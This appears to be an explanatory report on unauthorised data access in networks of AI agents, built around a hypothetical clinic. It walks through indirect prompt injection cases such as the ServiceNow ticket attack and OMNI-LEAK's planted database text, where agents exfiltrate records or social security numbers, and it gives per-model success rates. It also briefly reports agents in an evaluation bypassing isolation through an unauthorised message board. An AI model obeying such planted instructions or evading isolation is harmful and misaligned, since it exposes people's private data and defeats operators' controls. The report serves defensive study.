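# Unauthorised access to data and decisions in networks of AI agents

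## AI agents that work together, and what counts as unauthorised access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function the program can call, such as one that queries a database, adds a calendar entry or sends an email. Two or more agents that pass each other tasks, results or stored information form an agent network. Businesses use such networks to split a job among agents with different specialities and access to the company's systems. This creates a security risk, because someone who influences one agent may reach data that another agent holds or change what another agent decides.

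*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the release or modification of information as unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls that information. By this definition, an agent can obtain information without authorisation even if every system it used allowed the request.

### Agents, tools and credentials

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent sends a language model a growing body of text, called the context. The context starts with only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and how the agent should behave. The program adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool. If the model returns a call, the program runs the tool,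 adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

Tools usually need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that a database or mail server requires before it responds. The program that connects the model to its tools can hold these credentials, so they never have to appear in the model's input. If that program holds a database key, any text that leads the model to call the database tool causes the program to use the key.

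An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Some agents use the same credential for every request, while others use the access rights of whoever is making the request. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a test system of the second kind, where a database agent could read a private table only when the user making the request had rights to that table.

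### A clinic with four agents

A hypothetical medical clinic runs four agents. The front-desk agent reads patients' emails and works out what each patient needs. The scheduling agent can read and change the appointment calendar, the records agent can look up patients' charts, and the messaging agent sends emails and texts in the clinic's name. When a patient writes to move a check-up, the front-desk agent asks the records agent whether the patient needs a blood test beforehand, gets a new time from the scheduling agent, and has the messaging agent send the confirmation.

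No outsider can log in to any of the four agents. But anyone who knows the clinic's email address can send text to the front-desk agent, which can send requests to both the agent that reads charts and the agent that sends mail.

The clinic uses an orchestrator with workers, and the front-desk agent is the orchestrator. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their answers. In the version that Naik and colleagues describe, only the orchestrator can see the whole system, and each worker operates without information about the others. This limits what an attacker gains from capturing one worker, but the worker's answers still go back to the orchestrator and can influence what it does next.

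Agents can also work as peers. If the scheduling agent could query the records agent directly, and the records agent could send tasks back, no central agent would see the exchange. In a hierarchy, orchestrators direct other orchestrators. A hospital group, for example, might run a regional agent that gives tasks to the front-desk agents of twenty clinics, each with its own worker agents. In a long chain, the agent that opens a file may be several steps removed from the person who asked for it.

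All of these arrangements rely on internal channels that the user does not see, such as messages between agents or a shared memory. The security company Palo Alto Networks notes that end users typically see only the final, consolidated response. It also considers the risk lower when one administrator controls every agent than when agents from different organisations work together.

### Two protocols that connect agents

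The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects an agent to its tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application opens a separate connection to each server, and the servers supply tools and data. The host keeps the full conversation and should pass each server only the information that server needs. The maintainers acknowledge in the Model Context Protocol specification that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles, so whoever builds the application is responsible for consent and access control. Many people now build with MCP. When the maintainers released the current version in July 2026, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

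Agent2Agent, or A2A, connects one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes an agent card that describes its skills, address and security requirements, so that other agents can find it and give it tasks. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that reads the restaurant's stock list through MCP and then orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent can propose a substitute or request more information before it completes the order.

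The calling agent cannot see what the supplier's agent does internally. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, calls the remote agent opaque because the calling agent sees a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but no tools, memory or plan. If the clinic sent a blood-test order to an outside laboratory's agent, it would learn the task's progress and result, but not which other programs had read the order.

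### Authentication, authorisation and least privilege

Both protocols include ways to check identity, but that is only part of controlling access. Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether that party may have what it asks for. At the clinic, authentication confirms that a request for a chart comes from the front-desk agent, and authorisation determines whether that agent may see a psychiatric note in the chart. A network can authenticate every request correctly and still fail at authorisation, because a genuine front-desk agent acting on a stranger's email passes every identity check.

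Delegation, in which one party lets another act with some of its authority, makes authorisation harder to judge. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated a related difficulty by asking whether a user named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Checking O'Hara's own permissions is not enough, because O'Hara might be allowed to change the list of people with access, or to change who controls that list, and so on. In an agent network, one must also check whether O'Hara can write something that an agent with access to the file will read.

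The best-known remedy in the 1975 paper is least privilege. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. For agents, the principle has to cover time as well, so that a permission ends when the task does. The clinic's front-desk agent needs only a yes or no on whether a patient requires a blood test. It does not need the chart, and it no longer needs the answer once it has booked the appointment.

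Two of the paper's other principles apply directly to agent networks. One is to check every access to every object for authority, so a request can't be approved just because it came from a familiar agent. The other is to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, since anything that several users share is a possible path for information between them. A memory that all four clinic agents can read and write is such a path. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look.

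### The confused deputy

Least privilege does not help when a program misuses a permission it needs. The standard example is a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in the system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

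The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf without anyone breaking in. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission that came with its place in the system. When the compiler opened a file, it could not indicate which of the two it was relying on.

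The obvious fixes did not satisfy him. If the compiler blocked writes to the billing file by name, the other sensitive files in the directory would still be exposed, and if it blocked writes to the whole directory, it would stop people who had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

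Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold a ticket for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

The clinic's records agent is in the same position as the compiler. It is authorised to read charts, but if a stranger's email leads the front-desk agent to request a chart and the records agent supplies it, the records agent has used its authority on the stranger's behalf.

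### Indirect prompt injection

Hardy's user had to supply a file name in a slot meant for file names, but an attacker who faces a language model can use ordinary prose. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In the indirect form, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent then follows them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form in 2023. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) credits this early work with showing how retrieved content blurs the line between data and instructions. For example, when a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, a candidate can hide a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The model then treats the line as part of its task.

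The weakness comes from how models take in text. An agent receives instructions from its developer and user, along with web pages, emails and documents that anyone could have written. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how all of this goes into a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and passes through the same layers of the network. The architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers can and should mark off outside material with labels and warnings, but the model has to interpret these as text too, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they do not create a hard security boundary either.

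Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that no equivalent guarantee exists for a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubted that anyone will ever eliminate the problem completely.

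Defences are still useful, because an instruction injected into an email succeeds only if the model follows it. Choi and colleagues found that the best agent defences stopped nearly all injected instructions in their tests, but did much worse against false data that the model mistook for trusted data, such as a forged sender's name. Designers therefore have to plan for attacks that get through. An agent can change files and send messages, and as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, those effects can persist after the agent has finished.

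David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, while the clinic's front-desk agent reads a stranger's email, it could do no more than the stranger could. The rule is attractive, but patients write in because they want the clinic to do things they cannot do themselves, so some other step has to establish who the patient is and what that patient may request.

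### Data, decision logic and the sources of unauthorised access

An intruder may target data, such as charts, addresses or bills, or an agent's decision logic. Decision logic is whatever determines the agent's choices: its instructions, memory, tool descriptions, plan and rules for choosing other agents. Intruders can benefit from reading decision logic as well as altering it. In a demonstration by Palo Alto Networks, a malicious agent obtained another agent's instructions, tool list and chat history. Knowing which tools an agent has helps an intruder misuse them later. Altering decision logic can do harm without exposing any data. For example, an intruder could plant a false rule in the front-desk agent's memory that sends every referral to one particular specialist.

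The person behind the attempt may be an outsider. Naik and colleagues give the example of a customer whose complaint goes automatically into a company database, where an agent later reads it. At the clinic, an outsider could make the attempt by email.

Their other candidate is an insider with few rights, such as a junior employee who can add entries to a public table but cannot open the private one. The clinic's equivalent is a receptionist who is allowed to write notes in the calendar but not to read charts. The receptionist's note could take effect when a doctor, who is allowed to read charts, asks the agents about that day's appointments. Login checks are little use against this attack because the receptionist has a valid account.

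An agent can also cause unauthorised access by acting outside its task, with no attacker involved. For example, if the messaging agent can't find a phone number, it might request the patient's whole chart to look for one. An agent may also belong to someone else and be hostile from the start, which matters more once a network accepts tasks and answers from other organisations. According to Palo Alto Networks, developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with by default.

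Agents can leak private information through ordinary oversharing, even when there is no attacker and no agent misbehaves. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) lists this among the threats to agent communication, noting that agents may inadvertently reveal private content over several rounds of exchange, especially when sensitive material stays in the context between rounds. Suppose the records agent answers the question about the blood test with a summary of the chart, and the messaging agent copies the reason for the test into a text to a phone that the patient shares with family. Every agent was genuine and had permission for each step it took, but the patient never agreed to the disclosure. No failed login or blocked request would alert the clinic, so to find the leak it would need an audit trail, a record of who obtained what, when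 and on whose authority.

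## Listing what each agent can reach, directly and through others

An audit trail can show how the reason for a blood test ended up on a shared phone only if it covers every agent that handled the information. The clinic therefore needs a list of its agents and what each one can reach. An agent can directly reach whatever it can open with its own credentials, which the clinic can read from the agent's configuration. It can indirectly reach whatever it can get by asking another agent. The clinic has to calculate this indirect reach, and the result includes only the paths the data could take. The paths it actually takes depend on the models, the software that connects them and the layout of the network.

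### What to list

In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to maintain visibility of their agent systems. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance covers systems in which each agent has its own language model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data sources, memory and outputs. An inventory of agents can start with a column for each of these. It also needs each agent's credentials, with their expiry dates, and the name of its owner, the person who is responsible for the agent and can switch it off.

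For the clinic, the entries that matter most for access might look like this:

| Agent | Owner | Credential | Direct permissions | Who can put text in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | Office manager | Mailbox token | Read patients' emails | Anyone who knows the clinic's address |
| Scheduling | Office manager | Calendar key | Read and change appointments | Receptionists, other agents |
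| Records | Medical director | Chart database key | Look up charts | Clinical staff, outside laboratories, other agents |
| Messaging | Office manager | Mail and text-message key | Send messages in the clinic's name | Other agents |

The last column is there because of indirect prompt injection. The front-desk agent is the only one that any stranger can write to, but it would come near the bottom if the clinic ranked its agents by how sensitive their credentials are, since its token opens only a mailbox.

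Links between agents need their own entries, which must say more than that two agents are "connected". *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses three maps: which agents can message which others, who can approve a protected action such as a payment, and who can request that action. A link on the message map does not give an agent the power to approve actions or access to a tool. At the clinic, the front-desk agent might be able to ask the records agent about a psychiatric note but have no say in whether the note may be released.

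### Calculating indirect reach

Each of the four agents has one set of direct permissions, so the clinic starts with 4 agent-to-permission pairs. If every agent can call every other, each can use its own set and the other three, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Twelve of those pairs do not appear in any agent's configuration.

Now suppose the clinic allows only three links: front desk to scheduling, scheduling to records, and scheduling to messaging. An agent's reach includes its own permission set, those of every agent it can call, those of every agent that those agents can call, and so on until no new agents turn up. The front-desk agent reaches all four permission sets, because it can call scheduling, which can call records and messaging. The scheduling agent reaches three, and the records and messaging agents reach only their own. The total across the four agents is 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9.

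The clinic's original arrangement, in which the front-desk agent calls each of the other three directly, also has three links but gives 7 pairs.

| Agent | Every agent can call every other | Calls pass through scheduling | Front desk calls the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front desk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scheduling | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Records | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Messaging | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 7 |

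Removing links helps if someone misleads the messaging agent, because that agent can no longer ask for charts. It doesn't help if a stranger's email misleads the front-desk agent, which reaches all four sets in every arrangement. The clinic should therefore check the row for each exposed agent before the total.

The clinic can still limit what the front-desk agent can reach through a path. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) states the usual rule that if a path crosses links with scopes C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, the authority at the far end is at most C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ, the set of operations that every link allows. Suppose the front-desk agent can ask the scheduling agent to book an appointment, move one, or find out whether a patient needs a blood test. The scheduling agent can ask the records agent about blood tests and current medication. The question about blood tests is the only operation on both lists, so all the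 front-desk agent can learn from the charts is whether a patient needs one.

That bound holds only if a program enforces it at each link. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents often pass authority to each other without explicitly narrowing it, so an agent asked only to summarise a document may inherit permission to change it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) found no widely deployed authorisation system that completely solves the problem for agents that delegate to each other. If the clinic's records agent uses its full database key to answer whatever the scheduling agent asks, the clinic should count all the chart permissions as within the front-desk agent's reach.

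### Requests and information can travel in opposite directions

When calls pass through scheduling, the records agent cannot call any other agent, so its reach is 1. But the chart data in its answers can still leave the clinic, because the scheduling agent receives those answers and can include them in a request to the messaging agent, which can send them outside.

Bishop and Snyder (1979) drew this distinction in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. In a *de jure* transfer, a user acquires direct authority to read information. In a *de facto* transfer, the user acquires the information itself, usually as a copy. Formal models of the time dealt mainly with authority. The Take/Grant model, for example, specifies exactly when a user can obtain the right to open a file. A user who cannot obtain that right may still get the contents from someone who has it.

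*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents, already in use at businesses, that pass a task to another agent running under its own credentials. The first agent receives output that the second used its own permissions to produce. No permissions are transferred, so a review of each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong.

The clinic therefore needs a second map for information. A request carries data to the agent that receives it, and a reply carries data back, so a link that allows free text both ways needs two arrows. When calls pass through scheduling, every agent exchanges text with the scheduling agent, so data from any agent could reach any other. This brings the count back to 16 pairs, even though the request map has only 9.

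If the messaging agent can reply only "sent" or "failed", it cannot pass on the phone numbers it holds, and the number of pairs falls to 13. The order of events also matters, because chart data can reach the messaging agent only if the scheduling agent consults the records agent before requesting the message or remembers charts from earlier tasks. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* therefore models delegation between agents separately from the flow of data between their actions.

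### Seven channels to check

Agents can expose data through other channels besides messages. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) distinguish seven channels and present a benchmark for measuring leakage through them. They measured three channels at full scale, took smaller samples from two and only demonstrated the remaining two.

| Channel | Example at the clinic | Leakage in AgentLeak |
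|---|---|---|
| Final output | The confirmation the patient receives | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | A question to the records agent | 68.8% of runs |
| Tool inputs | The text of a new calendar entry | 62–86%, depending on the model (sample) |
| Tool outputs | The chart that the database returns | Demonstration only |
| Shared memory | Notes that all four agents can read | 46.7% of runs |
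| Logs | The record of an agent's steps | Higher than tool inputs (sample) |
| Stored files | A saved referral letter | Demonstration only |

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires only 3 of them, according to two experts in the relevant profession. Five language models worked through every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. This produced 4,979 usable traces, each covering both runs. A channel counted as leaking if it contained at least one field that the task did not require. Models usually reword what they pass on, so the researchers used another language model to look for paraphrases, which made up 82% of the detected leaks.

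When two agents divided the work, the final output leaked data in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator also received more structured prompts, which may explain part of the improvement. But the two-agent runs also had internal channels that a single agent doesn't have, and 68.9% of them leaked data in at least one of the final output, messages or shared memory.

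In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. Among the runs that leaked, about 60% had a clean final output, so a check of final outputs would miss them. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate the problem by describing 41.7% as the share of violations such a check would miss, because that figure also counts runs without any leak in the total. Healthcare was the worst of the four fields, with an internal leak and a clean final output in 62.4% of its runs.

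Not everyone would call all of this leakage. AgentLeak counts a leak if the records agent sends the scheduling agent a full chart when a yes or no would do, even if nobody outside the clinic ever sees the chart. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between a breach of the rule that agents should share only what a task requires, a greater risk of later exposure, and an actual disclosure to an unauthorised party. Their benchmark mainly measures the first. They defend this strict standard by pointing to privacy laws that limit even internal use of personal data, and to the chance that someone later captures an agent or reads its logs. An organisation that trusts all its agents and secures its logs could reasonably accept some of this sharing. Under the definition in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, whether the sharing is a leak would depend on the wishes of whoever controls the information.

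These rates are out of date. All five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, came out in 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Messages leaked data in anywhere from 28.1% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large, but for every model they leaked more often than final outputs did.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much leaks when nobody is attacking. In the main results, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, slightly more than in runs with a strong one. A smaller test of four software frameworks found a rate of only 28–35% without an attack. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main results, but attacks cannot explain it if the attack-free runs leaked just as much.

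### How the layout changes who receives the data

AgentLeak had only two agents in each network, so it could not test what happens when a network grows. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 of AgentLeak's scenarios in six layouts each. The starting point was a coordinator with one worker. The larger layouts were a coordinator with six workers, a seven-agent hierarchy, and networks of four, seven and ten peers. The added agents had no right to see the protected value.

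Surface leakage, meaning any unauthorised disclosure in any channel, stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios in every layout. Disclosure to the added agents was 0% by definition in the two-agent layout, which has no added agents, so comparing the larger layouts is more informative. Among those, the rate ranged from 34.4% for the coordinator with six workers to 52.2% for the hierarchy.

The 52.2% comes from runs with an adversary inside the network, but the hierarchy reached 49.9% without one, so most of the exposure came from agents doing their ordinary work. Exposure also did not simply rise with the number of agents. Without an adversary, the rates for four, seven and ten peers were 45.6%, 44.1% and 44.7%. If the clinic tested only whether private data had leaked, it would rate all these layouts about the same and miss the difference in who received the data.

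The software that connects the agents made a much larger difference. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios with the same model, Qwen3-32B, on eight frameworks (software libraries for building agent networks). Leakage ranged from 43.38% with AutoGen to 0.29% with Google's Agent Development Kit. Four frameworks leaked more than 20% and four less than 1%, though the differences among the lowest four were too small to rank them. The model also mattered. With GPT-5-mini, 57–66% of scenarios in the larger layouts exposed the value to an added agent, compared with 9–12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

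Traces from the hierarchy suggest one reason why frameworks differ. In AutoGen, an added agent received the value in 34.0% of runs when at least one added agent was a single step from the agent that first had it, but in only 2.8% when all of them were further away. In LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. AutoGen's agents pass messages, so a value travels further only if each agent along the way repeats it. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider this explanation plausible but have not ruled out others, such as how each framework schedules its agents.

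*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much private information an attacker inside a network can recover at different distances from the agent that holds it. Its test, MAMA, gives one agent a private document and instructs another, the attacker, to seek information as though the shared task required it. The agents then exchange messages for up to ten rounds. In a six-agent chain running Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 21.8% of the private items from a neighbour, 13.5% from two steps away, 6.4% from three and 1.3% from the far end. Most leaks occurred in the first few rounds, so keeping conversations short offers little protection.

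With the same model, a fully connected network of six agents leaked 25.3% and a chain 13.0%, averaged over the positions of attacker and target. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend sparse or hierarchical layouts. MAMA's agents see only their neighbours' messages, so they have to retell information at each step, much as in AutoGen, where the hierarchy exposed less than the peer networks (24.7% against up to 37.5%). In LangGraph, the hierarchy exposed the most. Together, the two studies suggest that distance protects data when agents have to retell it but does little when they read from a common store. If all four clinic agents share a memory, routing calls through the scheduling agent may achieve very little.

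The benefit of a sparse layout is also hard to see in models that leak less. With GPT-4o-mini and six agents, Liu and colleagues measured leakage of 5.3% for a tree and 4.3% for a fully connected network, a difference well within the variation between runs. MAMA's models are from the same generation as AgentLeak's, so its results are better evidence of how distance affects leakage than of how much a current system would leak.

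A map of possible paths can also make a network look riskier than it is. When Ogundoyin and Ikram added a reachability rule to RECONS, their filter for data passing between agents, the rule would have blocked 14 of 17 disclosures that the policy allowed. In those cases, a permitted recipient had a path to an unauthorised agent but did not necessarily send the data along it. Seventeen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the same problem would arise in any well-connected network. The clinic can use its map to decide which paths to examine, but if it refused every request that could lead to a risky path, its agents could do little work.

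### Forgotten agents and outdated lists

An inventory also has to include agents that nobody uses any more. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said this happens because in most companies nobody owns the agent, so nobody removes anything when it falls out of use.

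Some of these agents may still have a purpose. An agent that prepares a quarterly report would look dormant after 60 days but not after 180, so the 44% is the safer estimate of how many are forgotten. Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers may not be typical.

A dormant agent is a risk if someone else can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents would run in response to an unsigned webhook from outside the organisation. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and without a signature the program cannot verify who sent the request. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent with all its stored access. Of all the agents examined, active and dormant, 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's own configuration.

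Suppose the clinic set up a fifth agent last winter to remind patients about flu vaccinations, with its own key to the chart database. The campaign ended, the employee who built it left, and nobody added the agent to the list. If every agent can call every other, the clinic now has 25 agent-to-permission pairs but believes it has 16. The extra agent may also have a webhook that lets in people who could never contact the records agent.

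Staff can also create agents without telling whoever keeps the inventory. In a survey commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, the Cloud Security Alliance found that many organisations lack a real-time inventory and that unsanctioned agents appear early in adoption. An agent's inventory entry can also be incomplete. Arrakis found agents connected to services outside their listed integrations.

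Agents can create links that nobody planned. In August 2026 the research organisation METR published an investigation of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation at OpenAI. According to Pogorelec, the agents found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A list of permitted links would have shown none between them. An organisation has to compare its list with the calls and data transfers its agents make to notice such links, and recalculate what each agent can reach when the two differ.

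## How data has been taken through messages between agents

Unplanned links can also come from a product's default settings, as they did in one of three published demonstrations in which agents passed protected data to someone who had no right to it. Researchers carried out all three on test systems, so no company or customer lost anything. In a real theft in October 2026, attackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of the company's AI tools along the way, but published accounts give little detail about what the tool did.

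### A ticket that enlisted a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run their help desks, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that users with few rights could use those agents to get a record they were not allowed to open. He did this without stealing a password or changing any access rules.

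Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One summarises help-desk tickets, and the other can read, create and update records in many tables. He also set up a user who could open new tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to file a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator ran the summarising agent on this ticket, it called on the more capable agent, which read a ticket the user could not read and copied its contents into the user's own ticket.

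The agents did this with the administrator's privileges. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, even if someone else wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's access rules stopped the user from opening the record directly, but did not stop an agent working for an administrator. Costello left ServiceNow's prompt injection protection on throughout, but it did not prevent the attack. In other tests, he got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

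The two agents could work together because of three default settings:

- The language model supports agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find and call each other. This was true of both models on offer, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI.
- Agents that a company deploys to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant, join the same team automatically.
- An agent becomes discoverable to its team as soon as someone publishes it.

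When a task needs another agent, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents and picks the most suitable one. Ten agents published to one channel could have up to 100 agent-to-permission pairs, counted in the same way as the clinic's agents, even if the company that published them thinks of them as ten separate helpers.

The attack depends on these defaults, but according to AppOmni it works only if the agents' tools also run without asking the user. The company therefore recommends supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it runs, for any tool that can change records or send email. Administrators should also check a ServiceNow system setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if even one of them does.

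Supervision protects data only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. An administrator who has asked an agent to categorise a ticket might well approve a step described as "update ticket", but would be more likely to object if the screen showed that the agent was about to copy text from one person's ticket into another's.

AppOmni's other main recommendation is to split agents into teams, each with one narrow job, so that an agent that reads outside text cannot call one with wide powers. This limits the damage but does not prevent the deception. It also does less for an agent that both reads outside text and has wide powers. The record management agent can read and change tickets, and could still do both in a team of its own.

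ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it revised its documentation to make the risk clearer. In remarks quoted by The Hacker News, Costello likewise said that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and was to be expected from certain default options. But the disclosure was still unauthorised in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because whoever controlled the closed ticket had not agreed to release it. Customers who wait for a security patch may never get one, since ServiceNow does not regard the behaviour as a flaw.

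AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, showed that the route existed in a widely used product with the built-in protection turned on. It did not publish a success rate, and measuring one would take repeated trials.

### OMNI-LEAK's three agents

Naik and colleagues ran such trials for OMNI-LEAK, published in February 2026. Their basic system has an orchestrator that takes the user's question, a database agent that looks up employees, and a notification agent that writes and sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one, which holds the employees' social security numbers. When a user has no right to the private table, the database agent cannot open it for that user or learn that it exists. An attacker without that right therefore cannot get the private data by typing a request to the orchestrator, however persuasive the wording.

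The attack depends on someone with more access than the attacker using the system. In the study, the attacker never contacts the agents, but can write to one text field in the public table and leaves instructions there. Later, a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department an employee works in, and the database agent reads the planted text while looking for the answer. If the attack works, the database agent retrieves the private numbers, its reply leads the orchestrator to order an email, and the notification agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

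The researchers wrote ten such texts, each in two versions, only one of which used knowledge of how the database was laid out. They tried each version with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, from 5 to 100 rows per table, and repeated each combination ten times. This gave 3,000 runs for each of five models. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

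| Model | Success rate when the attacker knew the layout | Success rate when the attacker did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 9 to 1 in 33 | 1 in 14 to 1 in 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 to 1 in 23 | 1 in 34 to 1 in 56 |
| o4-mini | 1 in 500 with the smallest database, otherwise none | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |

Each range covers the three database sizes, which made no consistent difference. The paper gives conflicting values for two results, and the ranges here include both values for each.

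Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout adds little protection, which is roughly right for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-4.1 leaked 45% to 68% less often when the attacker did not know the layout. That reduction is useful, though it would not be enough by itself.

The rates are also averages over texts that varied widely in effectiveness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the medium-sized database and a known layout, the least effective kind of text succeeded about once in 150 runs and the most effective about once in 8. Because a real attacker would not choose at random, anyone who uses figures like these to judge a system should look at the highest success rate for any kind of text as well as the average.

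### The model that resisted

Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak once in 3,000 runs, but those runs were repeated trials of the same 20 texts. The same result from a random sample of everything an attacker might write would mean that the true rate was very probably below 1 in 1,000. Repeated trials of 20 texts are much weaker evidence about a text that nobody has tried yet.

Claude Sonnet 4 did leak data in two other systems that Naik and colleagues tested, neither of which had a notification agent. One had an orchestrator and a database agent, and the other had only the database agent. Neither could send email, so the attacker planted text with instructions to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. When the attacker knew the layout, the model copied the numbers about once in every 9 to 15 runs. When the attacker didn't know the layout, the model never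 copied them as a lone database agent, but with an orchestrator it did so between once in 78 and once in 500 runs. The paper's main text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the only model that withstood all the attacks, but this is true only of the systems that could send email.

The researchers kept the wording of the attacks nearly identical in all the systems. In the logs from the system with email, the database agent described the planted entry as a likely malicious injection and ignored it. In a log from the system without email, it mistook the entry for a genuine message about a prerequisite. Naik and colleagues hypothesise that Anthropic may have trained the model to spot phishing, so that a suspicious email address made it more likely to treat the entry as an attack. Whatever the cause, a test of the clinic's messaging agent would be poor evidence about an attack that moves chart data into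 the shared calendar.

### What the orchestrator adds

Planted text can also mislead an agent working alone. Naik and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across their four systems in whether a network made this worse. The largest system added a report agent and a calendar agent. But the attacker's goal was not the same in all four. The fairest comparison is between the two systems without email, which share a goal and differ only in whether an orchestrator sits between the user and the database agent.

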